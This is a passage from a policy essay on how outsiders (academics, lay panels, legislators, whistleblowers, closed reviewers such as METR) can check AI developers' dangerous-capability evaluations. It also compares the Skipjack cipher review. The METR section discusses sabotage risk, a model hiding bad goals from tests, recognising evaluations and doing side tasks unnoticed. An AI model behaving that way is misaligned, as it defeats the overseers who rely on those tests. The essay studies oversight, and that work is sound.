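The Commission has done more to enforce the separate duty to share public data. It accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress and fined X €120 million in a case that included X's treatment of researchers. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* (2026) calls this the first fine under the Act. It shows that the Commission can penalize a company for obstruction, but not that vetted access to non-public data works. Nobody can judge what academics would find in that data until somebody gets it.

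The delays would matter even more for AI. A regulator has 80 working days, about four months, to decide on an application, and may extend the deadline. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so an academic who applied for the first model's records on the day of its release could still have been waiting when the second came out. Vetting researchers and their institutions in advance would shorten the wait, because only the project would then need approval. Even then, academics would be better suited to checking a developer's methods over several models than to advising on a particular release.

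### ChatGPT comes under Article 40

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had put an AI chatbot under the Act's strictest rules. OpenAI had four months to comply (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*), so vetted researchers should be able to request its data from January 2027. The risks they may study include negative effects on public security and public health, which could plausibly cover help with a cyberattack or a pathogen.

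It is much less certain that researchers could see records of capability evaluations. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not decided this. OpenAI could also object that evaluation transcripts are confidential or that sharing them would weaken its security.

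Even a successful request would give researchers only data, not a model they could use to try better elicitation. A model that OpenAI uses only internally would probably fall outside the scheme because it has no public users. Article 40 looks more promising for checking safeguards after release. A vetted team might ask how often ChatGPT's filters miss requests for dangerous help, which outsiders can hardly estimate from their own accounts.

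Academics could also gain access under the EU's AI Act if the Commission appoints them as experts. Under the Code of Practice, developers are supposed to use independent evaluators, whose expertise can be academic as well as professional, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains. However, the developer picks the evaluators.

### What developers offer now

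AI developers most often offer academic researchers free or discounted use of their models. Anthropic gives free credits for safety research through its External Researcher Access Program, which does not include non-public models. OpenAI subsidises research on the risks and social effects of its products, and particularly invites applicants with little funding. Credits help a doctoral student repeat a published test on a public model, though the model's refusals may spoil the result.

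Anthropic also funds and mentors outside researchers through a fellowship that more than 200 people have joined since early 2025. Anthropic says over 65% of them have published work from it. The fellows investigate some of the company's highest-priority questions, so the programme is better at training future reviewers than at providing independent ones.

Access to less restricted models goes mainly to people who want to use them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that security teams and life scientists can apply for access through two verification programmes. Anthropic keeps their prompts and the model's responses for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. An earlier Anthropic announcement, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, describes the cyber programme as reducing safeguards for teams working on systems they are authorised to protect.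 Neither page mentions checking Anthropic's evaluations as a purpose of the programmes.

OpenAI's terms are slightly more permissive. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists biosecurity research among the approved uses, so a study of how much a model helps novices might qualify if the applicant described it and OpenAI agreed. The applicant's organisation must have controls against insider threats and report any misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion. This helps it stop an attacker who has passed the vetting, but researchers must also consider that they could lose access if they publish an unfavourable finding.

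A virologist admitted to one of these programmes could run new virology questions to see whether the score in the system card is roughly right, and could show that the model has an ability the developer missed. However, the virologist would not receive the transcripts of the original tests, the graders' instructions or the snapshot that the developer tested. These programmes therefore let people chosen by the developer partially check a result after release, but not check how the developer reached its conclusion.

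### Terms of service and the safe harbour

Researchers without special permission run a legal risk. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Leading developers' terms of service prohibited much of what safety research involves, such as getting past a model's safeguards. A company could close a researcher's account or sue, possibly under American laws against computer hacking and breaking digital locks.

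Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation of how they enforced their policies, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. Several companies promised not to pursue people who reported conventional security flaws, but the promises generally did not cover research into harmful answers. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

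The review informally describes how researchers responded. Some chose to study milder problems or shared their findings only with friends. Many had the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its access programme. Longpre and colleagues admit that this account is skewed, since it draws on their own circle and leaves out people whom the rules deterred entirely. It could therefore understate the problem.

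"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies voluntarily commit to two "safe harbours" for researchers. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing flaws. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts. To tell researchers from attackers, it could let trusted universities or nonprofits authorise accounts, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Neither commitment would protect anyone from criminal charges.

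OpenAI extended its protection to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft, though Longpre and colleagues still thought the wording was ambiguous. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a brief by several of the same researchers, found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection. Verification programmes have since allowed some vetted users to do work that safeguards would otherwise block, but this permission does not in itself protect them from action by the company.

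Longpre and colleagues argue that the proposal would not help attackers, because anyone who broke the rules would lose its legal protection. That is convincing for research on bias or copyright, but losing protection will not deter someone who already has the missing step for a biological weapon. Universities should therefore authorise accounts before the work starts when researchers want to get past biology safeguards. An appeal after suspension is probably enough for most other studies. Developers have little excuse for refusing the legal promise in either case, since they could still block dangerous requests.

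A safe harbour would protect outside researchers who test a released model, but it would not give them access to the developer's records or unreleased models.

### Studying open-weight models instead

Academics can avoid most of these obstacles by downloading a model. When Longpre and colleagues wrote, most of the research they knew of used either OpenAI's models or Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone could download. Researchers could run hostile tests on Llama on their own machines without risking suspension of their accounts. An open-weight model also stays the same, so other laboratories can repeat an experiment on an identical copy. Researchers can examine its internal states and retrain it, which developers of closed models rarely allow.

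This makes open models useful for checking the evaluation methods themselves. A team could check whether fine-tuning brings out abilities that expert prompting misses, or whether an automatic grader approves DNA designs that would fail in a laboratory. If a method proves unreliable on several open models, a developer that uses it on a closed model should have to explain why it would be reliable there.

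The results can also cast doubt directly on a developer's claim. If an open model gives novices substantial help with a laboratory task, a developer that says its stronger model gives none has probably tested it badly. But an open model's failure is weak evidence about what a newer closed model can do, because open models lagged months behind closed ones in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. It is even weaker evidence about an unreleased model, whose training and tools outsiders may know nothing about.

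Publishing a way past an open model's safeguards can be riskier too, since the developer cannot fix the copies people have downloaded. Researchers who need no permission to run such a study should still have a biosecurity specialist read the paper before they post it.

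## What people outside the expert circle can review

Testing a model requires both skill and permission. Most people who would suffer from a missed danger have neither, and security concerns make them the hardest group to include in an extended peer review. But several of the most contested parts of a capability evaluation contain nothing that would help an attacker.

### Questions that need no hazardous detail

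Someone who has never read a virology transcript could still ask a developer:

- Which harms do you test for, and which have you left out?
- How much risk do you accept? Anthropic called the remaining risk from Mythos 5.1 low but not negligible, and people may want to know how low that is.
- Who bears the risk, and who gets the benefit?
- Where is the threshold, and has it moved? Anyone can compare "significantly help" with "functionally substitute".
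- Who chose the reviewers, and whom did they turn down?
- What kinds of material did you withhold, and why?

A statistician can also put some technical questions into ordinary language. The trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, would miss a doubling in the odds of success nearly two times in three. A panel can say whether it would rely on such a trial without understanding statistical power. The wording matters, though, because "would detect a doubling more than a third of the time" describes the same trial and sounds better. The panel should probably hear the figure from two people who disagree about the trial.

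The most severe threat scenarios are an exception, but a panel could still discuss them by category, such as diseases that spread between people, and say how much risk is too much.

### Four arrangements

Governments and companies have already tried several ways of involving people who are not specialists, mostly outside AI.

| Arrangement | Who sits | What they see | What power they have |
|---|---|---|---|
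| Community members of US biosafety committees | At least two people from outside the institution, alongside scientists and safety staff | Proposals for experiments | A vote on whether the work goes ahead |
| Legislators who oversee UK secret services | Nine members of the two Houses of Parliament | Highly classified material | They can question, report and recommend, but not give orders |
| Citizens' panels on AI | Members of the public, often drawn by lot | Public information and talks by experts | Usually advice only |
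| Lay people who see restricted material | Private citizens with clearance, or jurors | The restricted material itself | Sometimes a binding decision |

Since 1976, American institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have generally needed a biosafety committee's approval for genetic engineering experiments. NIH's August draft policy, *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend the committees' work to other biohazards and keep two voting seats for outsiders who represent the surrounding community. These outsiders are often scientists or biosafety experts themselves, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022).

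Unlike a laboratory, a model that people can use from anywhere has no neighbours, so an AI version of these committees would need another way to choose its community members. It could choose some at random and reserve other seats for people who would be the first to deal with an attack, such as hospital nurses or water supply operators.

### Legislators

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees MI5, MI6, GCHQ and several other secret bodies. The prime minister nominates its members after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. The committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) explains that members set their own agenda and question ministers and agency heads. An agency that wants a passage removed from a report must show the committee what damage publication would do, but the prime minister makes the final decision.

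The committee has had some influence. Its 2015 report on privacy contributed to a new surveillance law the next year, and the government accepted many of its recommendations on the National Security Act 2023. But it depends on staff who work for the Cabinet Office, parts of which it is supposed to oversee. Between 2013 and 2025 its staffing fell by over 40%, while annual spending by the organisations it oversees rose by £3 billion. Heads of the agencies often say that the committee's scrutiny gives them a "licence to operate", which is an argument for funding it properly.

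The AI Security Institute is not among the bodies the committee listed in that report. Ordinary parliamentary committees can question the institute, but they lack the secure storage and vetted staff to handle classified material routinely. Even arranging a meeting can take time. In a September letter to the institute's director, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), the MP Byrne complained that his committee's request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting. Parliament could fix the larger problem of access to classified material by adding the institute's restricted work to the Intelligence and Security Committee's remit, provided it also gave the committee people who understand AI.

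Members of the US Congress have mostly relied on briefings. In June 2026 Anthropic gave Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, a closed-door demonstration in which Mythos found a flaw in a banking system, withdrew money from accounts and then fixed the flaw. The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026) reports that this alarmed him. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan for a similar briefing in late July.

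A demonstration like this can convince legislators that a danger exists, but the developer picks the task, and legislators can't learn from a success what the developer's tests missed. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus in November. It plans to hear from independent experts and officials as well as developers, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). That should help its members ask better questions. But a caucus is an informal group, and only a committee can compel a company to produce records.

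### Citizens' panels

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a research model on the resulting principles. In early 2024 Belgium's government invited 60 randomly selected people to spend three weekends discussing the EU's approach to AI. Both exercises showed that ordinary people can discuss what they want from AI, but neither dealt with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The governments and companies that organise such panels can also ignore their conclusions.

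In 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave its citizens more influence over a dangerous technology. Harvard and MIT wanted to do genetic engineering experiments there under new federal guidelines that scientists had largely drafted. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the city set up a review board that met in public twice a week throughout the autumn. Scientists explained their plans to non-specialists, and the board held debates between people with competing safety proposals. If the board couldn't agree on rules the council would accept, the city might ban the research.

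The citizens asked for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. The council adopted the rules in February 1977, and Cambridge later became a centre of biotechnology. The universities would probably have attracted the industry anyway, but the review evidently did not drive it away.

This is good evidence that citizens can change safety rules when ignoring their advice carries a real penalty. AI developers could avoid a city's rules more easily than a university with a campus there could. A national panel would need a prior promise from the government or legislature to adopt its advice or explain why not.

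Not all citizens want this role. *Community recommendations on biobank governance* describes panels in Los Angeles and San Francisco that discussed biobanks, which store human tissue for research. Most participants wanted the community to help oversee the biobanks, but some worried about lay people supervising research they did not understand.

### Lay people who see the secrets

Members of the public sometimes see restricted material directly. Jurors in American criminal trials can see classified evidence without a security clearance, and the judge can instruct them not to reveal it. Courts accept the risk of disclosure because they think ordinary citizens should decide the verdict.

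The Assassination Records Review Board is a closer parallel. Congress created it in 1992 to decide which government files on President Kennedy's murder the public could see. Its five members were private citizens with clearances, including historians and an archivist. They could read the secret passages and order their release, and only the president could overrule them on executive branch files.

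A similar board could inspect what an AI developer has withheld. A member without scientific training would need a biosecurity specialist's advice on a virus protocol, but could recognise a passage that was merely embarrassing, or notice that a developer had given three different reasons for withholding the same thing. The Kennedy files were about 30 years old, so releasing one by mistake was less dangerous than releasing a new attack method would be. An AI board should start with the power to declare a redaction unjustified, and a specialist body should check the passage before anyone publishes it.

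A lay member with clearance cannot share everything with the people they are supposed to represent. To keep those people's trust, a government or another outside body should do the vetting instead of the developer, and there should be a right of appeal.

### Influence or approval?

The largest body of evidence on lay reviewers comes from research ethics boards, which approve studies on human volunteers. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 studies from around the world. Members who were neither scientists nor employees of the institution focused mostly on the consent form and relied heavily on scientists' opinions about the rest. Several studies found that scientists and doctors dominated the discussion.

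Non-scientists have a better experience on some boards than on others. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* cites a survey of 28 non-scientists on NIH's own boards, who said they contributed actively and their colleagues listened to them. Similar members at academic health centres felt ill prepared and not respected. These findings describe how members felt, and a member can feel heard without changing a decision. Scientists can also use their influence to serve their own interests. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* reports that some members of animal research committees took part to make sure the committees did not obstruct their own research.

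One finding is that non-scientists on ethics boards tended to describe themselves by the expertise they lacked, while members of separate community advisory boards saw themselves as experts on their own communities. An AI review body should therefore give its lay members a job of their own, such as judging whether the stated level of risk is acceptable, and let them report on it separately. It should also appoint more than one or two lay members. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* cites World Health Organization guidance that lay membership should not be merely symbolic and that boards need enough lay members to influence decisions.

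At a Columbia University biosafety meeting that Undark observed, a committee member from outside the university asked whether a laboratory's procedures were good enough to keep two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, from mingling. That member had expertise in clinical research, so the anecdote supports including skilled outsiders more than it supports including lay people.

### Employees and journalists

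Employees may know things that official reviewers miss, and journalists can publish them. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI employees felt the company had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Facts such as the length of a test help the public without helping an attacker.

Outsiders can also test whether a review exists at all. In 2004 the activist Edward Hammond asked 390 American biosafety committees for their minutes, which they had to provide on request. Many refused, and some seemed inactive. Hammond recalled that Utah State University's committee had not met in about ten years, or perhaps ever. When Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes in 2021, none supplied them in the first six weeks. Since June 2025, NIH has published the committees' membership lists and expected institutions to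 post their minutes online, as NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced. A journalist could similarly ask each AI developer who its auditor is, which claims the auditor is checking and how long the work will take, then publish the answers and refusals.

Employees take a bigger risk than journalists. In California, their main AI-specific protection is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with protecting internal reports and giving employees a secure way to make them. Employees can sue over retaliation, and from 2027 the state's attorney general will publish anonymised annual reports on whistleblowing, according to IAPP, an association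 of privacy professionals.

California's AI safety law leaves out many people and problems. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* explains that late concessions limited protection to selected safety staff and to cases of serious harm or extreme risk. METR's (2026) summary of the law gives the threshold as more than 50 people dead or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Covered staff may also report breaches of the Act. Even so, the law could be little help to an engineer in another department, or to a safety tester who thinks an evaluation was careless but not catastrophic. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and managers with authority to act, but does not mention journalists.

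Europe's formal protections are broader. The EU's Whistleblower Directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act explicitly from August 2, 2026, according to IAPP. The directive can also protect someone who goes public after official channels have failed, or when the danger is imminent. Elsewhere in the US, employees have few safeguards specific to their industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

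Even a protected employee should limit what they disclose because of information hazards. An employee can tell a reporter that a test lasted a week, that a manager overruled the biologists, or that a threshold changed after the results came in. A transcript containing a working method for making a pathogen should go only to a body with secure storage and someone able to understand it. A state attorney general's office may have neither. Whistleblower laws for AI should name a recipient that has both, and protect employees who give it the complete evidence.

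Developers could also use the hazard as an excuse to punish critics. After the Second World War, American officials targeted members of a scientists' group that had lobbied for civilian control of nuclear energy. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, the scientists' lawyers often could not see relevant information, supposedly for national security reasons. If a developer accuses an employee of leaking something dangerous, an independent specialist should decide whether it was dangerous, and the employee's lawyer should be able to see the evidence under secure conditions.

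### Delay, theatre and value judgements

Critics of lay review can point to Boston, where the city council has 30 days to examine proposals for the highest-risk biological research but, as of 2022, had never used its power to raise concerns. Kate Mellouk, a Boston University official, told Undark that the local rules slow research down and do not necessarily make anyone safer. The city's health commission replied that federal oversight cannot provide the assurance its inspections do. The council's power may still have made the university more careful, but nobody can tell from the record whether it did.

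The criticism that lay review is just for show is harder to dismiss. Three companies together run more than 1,000 biosafety committees for paying clients. One keeps a network of local people who can join a committee at short notice, and aims to finish each review within six business days. Companies have asked David Gillum, a prominent biosafety expert, to serve as a community member. An AI developer could just as easily fill a lay seat with someone who doesn't have time to read the papers and has no reason to object.

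These are good reasons to design lay review carefully, but they do not show that experts should set the thresholds alone. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a claim depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand stronger evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject claims, since they can state probabilities and let others decide what to do.

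The public can review judgements about how much risk is acceptable, because technical skill gives experts no special authority over them. This holds whether experts who declare a model safe have already made such a judgement, as Rudner argues, or should give only a probability and leave the judgement to someone else, as Jeffrey argues. Funtowicz also points out that specialists have biases of their own.

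An elected legislature has a stronger claim than a citizens' panel to impose a threshold on everyone, so the argument does not establish that a panel should decide. Experts would also still have to say whether any test could measure the threshold. A panel could meet once a year to recommend levels of acceptable risk, which the legislature would adopt or reject. Because the panel would not wait for a particular model, its work need not delay a release. It would need to meet at other times only if a developer wanted to change a threshold or release a model that had crossed one.

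## What a closed review can tell the public

A citizens' panel or legislature that sets a level of acceptable risk still has to find out whether a particular model stays below that level. When the evidence is secret, it depends on what the reviewers can publish. METR's reviews of developers' risk reports are some of the best recent examples of how much reviewers can disclose.

### Judging the redactions

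In 2025 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It gave METR the full report and the version with passages removed, and asked for public comment on the difference. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) put four questions:

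1. What kind of material is missing, and how much?
2. Are the publicly stated reasons for removing it good ones?
3. Do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. Does anything missing bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

The cuts were small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how one model generation differs from the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR attested to this, so readers know the rest of the text is complete. METR agreed that the missing details could help competitors or people planning misuse.

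The only cuts that mattered to METR's own assessment concerned how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models. METR asked for a summary, and Anthropic added one saying that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective computing power and some details of how the two models differed. Readers still don't have the estimate, but they know that it exists, that an outsider has seen it, and which claim depends on it.

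The next review also checked the reasons given for redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, covers five redactions. Anthropic said four protected intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. Anthropic made the fifth for "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR also thought that Anthropic could publish part of one redacted passage with little downside. These corrections are small, but making them required access to the redacted text.

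Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions privately, and METR did not review whether each answer belonged in the report. A developer could leave an awkward fact out of a report, and no redaction would then show that it was missing. A reviewer should therefore also say whether anything it learned in correspondence should be public.

The most useful part of a closed review for a reader in a hurry is probably its statement on whether the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states at the start that, with exceptions noted in the text, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". The companies had to approve any non-public evidence that METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. METR's later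 study of research at Anthropic, however, warned that the company had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Readers should give that study's conclusion less weight, and they know this only because METR was free to disclose the removal.

These cases suggest that the developer should mark every cut in place, give a reason for each and summarise what it can. An outside reviewer should read the missing text and say whether the reasons hold and whether the conclusion depends on that text. The developer should also set a date to reconsider each cut, because a training secret worth protecting in 2025 may be common knowledge two years later. Passages cut because they are hazardous need the same treatment. If the journals had cut the methods from the bird flu papers, readers would have wanted to know whether the missing methods supported the conclusions.

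### Answers given in private

Some evidence never reaches the public, so readers have to rely on a reviewer's attestation. Early in the 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's responses. It followed up on several points, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report. Readers can judge whether METR asked the right questions, but they have to trust Anthropic to have answered truthfully and METR to have noticed any evasive answers.

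The 2026 review is easier to check because it shows where private information changed METR's mind. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power. METR first rated the lack of information about the scan as a significant issue, then downgraded it to minor after seeing more results. METR told readers that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that Anthropic had done a basic human review of those. A reader who finds this insufficient can disagree with METR without seeing the results.

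In another case, Anthropic privately told METR that its own tests of the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score implied. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. An attestation that said only "our concerns were resolved" would have hidden METR's added doubt about those experiments.

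### Disagreement on the record

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it was much less satisfied with the reasoning. In tables rating each claim separately, METR said it was uncertain about one of the four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. Its two major objections were that the model might have recognised the tests and that the evidence for the limits of the model's abilities came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic's own employees.

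METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but nobody has it before a release. METR's agreement therefore doesn't show that the written case alone would have been enough to justify releasing the model.

Disagreements can also disappear while a review is being written. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. The numbers fell partly because Anthropic improved its report, which is one purpose of a review. But readers of the final version cannot see what the developer would have published if nobody had objected. In 2026 METR reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions of the Opus 4.6 report separately and explained the differences. METR (2026) recommends the first review, because it covers the report as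 METR originally received it. In May, METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, this time of Anthropic's case on automated research. Publishing both takes very little work, and every closed reviewer could do it.

None of these reviews dealt with biological weapons. The methods would carry over, but a biology report would probably need longer redactions.

### Delayed release and sealed documents

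A developer can also hold a finding back for a fixed time. Anthropic gave its lattice cryptography results to outside experts on November 16, 2026, and published them two weeks later with an assessment ready. A delay is easiest to defend when the developer commits to an end date, but it still leaves outsiders wondering whether anyone altered the document before publication.

A cryptographic hash can settle that. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. The common function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files that share one. To fix a secret document, the developer computes

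c = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function, m is the document, r is a long random number, and ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. The developer publishes c and keeps r and m. Later it gives r and m to the public, or only to a cleared reviewer, who repeats the calculation and checks that the result is c. Without the random number, an outsider could guess the contents of a short document, such as "the model failed", hash each guess and look for a match. The idea is older than computers. Robert Hooke published his law of springs in 1676 as an anagram and gave the solution two years later.

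In capability evaluations, a hash would be most useful for fixing the danger threshold before the test. A developer that cannot publish the score that would count as dangerous on a hazardous task could publish a hash of that threshold, run the test, and then let a reviewer confirm that the threshold had not changed. It could also hash each redacted passage separately, with a different random number for each, so that it could reveal one without revealing the rest.

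A hash does not show that a document is true or complete. A dishonest developer could publish hashes of ten different pass marks and later reveal the most convenient one, or refuse to reveal any. To prevent this, the developer should enter one hash per evaluation in a public register and give a sealed copy of the document to someone else.

### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

Readers can learn more from a redacted report if there is a standard for what a complete one contains. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts, sets one for chemical and biological tests. Its first version covers benchmarks (scored sets of tasks) and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. Its criteria include basic facts that developers often omit and many details of how they reached their conclusions.

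| Part of the report | What it should disclose |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The ability and threat scenario the test concerns; results that would rule the danger in or out; a sample question and response |
| Construction and grading | Number and type of questions; how the grading criteria were written and checked; agreement between human graders, or whether anyone compared an automatic grader with people or other graders |
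| Elicitation | The exact model version; active safeguards; the techniques used to bring out its abilities |
| Performance | Typical and best scores; uncertainty; number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Human comparison | Who the people were, how the developer recruited them and how their test differed, or why no comparison was suitable |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and what would have disproved it; whether the developer fixed that beforehand; forecasts for future models; time allowed for interpretation before release; notable disagreements |

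STREAM lets developers leave hazardous details out of the public report. Developers should instead give those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the report. McCaslin and colleagues flag the items most likely to need this, such as the sample question, which would probably be risky in virology. Developers may do the same for other items if they reasonably believe that disclosure would be against the public interest.

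That is a sensible default, but it leaves the first judgement about what is hazardous to the developer. The third party should say whether the omitted details meet the standard and whether it agrees that they are dangerous, as METR did for Anthropic's redactions. The interpretation items should rarely need this treatment, because an attacker gains nothing from learning that staff had four days to interpret the results or that two of them disagreed.

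STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a developer could do well by fully describing a poor test. But full reporting makes a poor test easier to recognise. McCaslin and colleagues mention that for its report on the o3 model, OpenAI changed a published benchmark about laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open questions to make it harder and more realistic. That may well have improved the test, but a reader unaware of the change could compare the score with older ones and wrongly conclude that the model was weak.

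### One result in NUSAP notation

A report can satisfy a checklist and still leave a non-specialist unsure how much to trust the main number. Funtowicz and Ravetz's NUSAP notation addresses this by attaching four qualifications to the number. It can be applied, for example, to the main result of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

| Part | What it records | The laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
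| Numeral | The figure | 0.79 |
| Unit | What the figure measures | Completion rate with AI divided by completion rate with the internet only |
| Spread | How far chance could move it | 0.24 to 2.62 (95% confidence interval) |
| Assessment | How far to trust it for the purpose at hand | Fairly good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices; poor evidence against a doubling, and on newer models |
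| Pedigree | How people produced it | Random assignment and blind judging, but only nine finishers, and harmless tasks in place of the dangerous ones |

The spread covers only chance. It would be no wider if the participants had been unlike any real attacker, so the notation needs a separate assessment. Users of NUSAP often score pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria. This trial might deserve a 4 for method, a 2 for the amount of data and a 2 for how well its tasks represent the real danger. Another reviewer might give the tasks a 1, and the two could then debate that specific score.

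A reviewer could publish all five parts for a secret test without describing the task, and readers would learn far more from them than from the statement "no significant uplift".

### Skipjack: five experts vouch for a secret cipher

The US government once relied on a closed review to win public trust in a secret design, and outsiders were later able to check the reviewers' conclusion. In April 1993 it announced an encryption system, soon known as Clipper after its chip, that would protect telephone calls and data from eavesdroppers but let officials with legal authority listen in. Each chip would send extra data from which officials could recover the encryption key, using secrets held by two escrow agencies. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it classified, and critics suspected a hidden backdoor.

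The president promised that respected outside experts would examine the cipher and report publicly. Gomes (1993), in *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe*, reported that NIST invited 11 people and that six declined. Those who accepted needed a security clearance and had to keep the cipher's workings secret. The five reviewers published their findings in July. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, reached three conclusions:

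1. Nobody would break Skipjack by trying every key in the next 30 to 40 years. Its keys were 24 bits longer than those of the older Data Encryption Standard (DES), so there were 2²⁴ times as many. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for breaking Skipjack to become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993.
2. There was no significant risk of a shortcut that avoided trying every key.
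3. The cipher's strength did not depend on keeping it secret.

The reviewers were open about their methods. A full evaluation would have taken many person-years, so they focused on the NSA's own design and evaluation process and added several tests of their own. They ran some of these on an NSA computer with help from NSA staff. They also disclosed that one of them, David Maher of AT&T, was working on a telephone device that used the chip. AT&T had a commercial interest in the system's success. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government had agreed to buy a significant quantity of these devices. A modern standard of independence would probably have excluded Maher from taking part in the verdict.

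Matt Blaze also worked for AT&T, as a researcher at Bell Laboratories. The NSA lent Blaze a device with a related chip and agreed that Blaze could publish the results. Blaze did not know how Skipjack worked, and did not need to know in order to test whether the device forced people to send the field that officials needed. In 1994 Blaze showed that a safeguard was so weak that a modified device could use the strong cipher and communicate with ordinary devices while still keeping the government out.

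The flaw undermined the wiretapping that was the reason for the scheme, but it did not expose anyone's messages to eavesdroppers. NIST (1994) replied that the design had met its basic objective of giving users security while letting agencies benefit from lawful wiretaps. That was hard to reconcile with the fact that users could build a device to defeat the wiretap, although many would never have bothered.

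This flaw was outside the scope of Brickell and colleagues' July report, which covered the cipher and left the wider system, including the field Blaze attacked, to a later report. Even before the July report, Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a rival product, had complained that there were "a million other places" to interfere with messages. The reviewers had also justified secrecy partly by arguing that publishing the cipher would let people build devices that evaded the wiretap. Blaze showed that people could do this without knowing the cipher, so that reason for secrecy was weaker than it looked.

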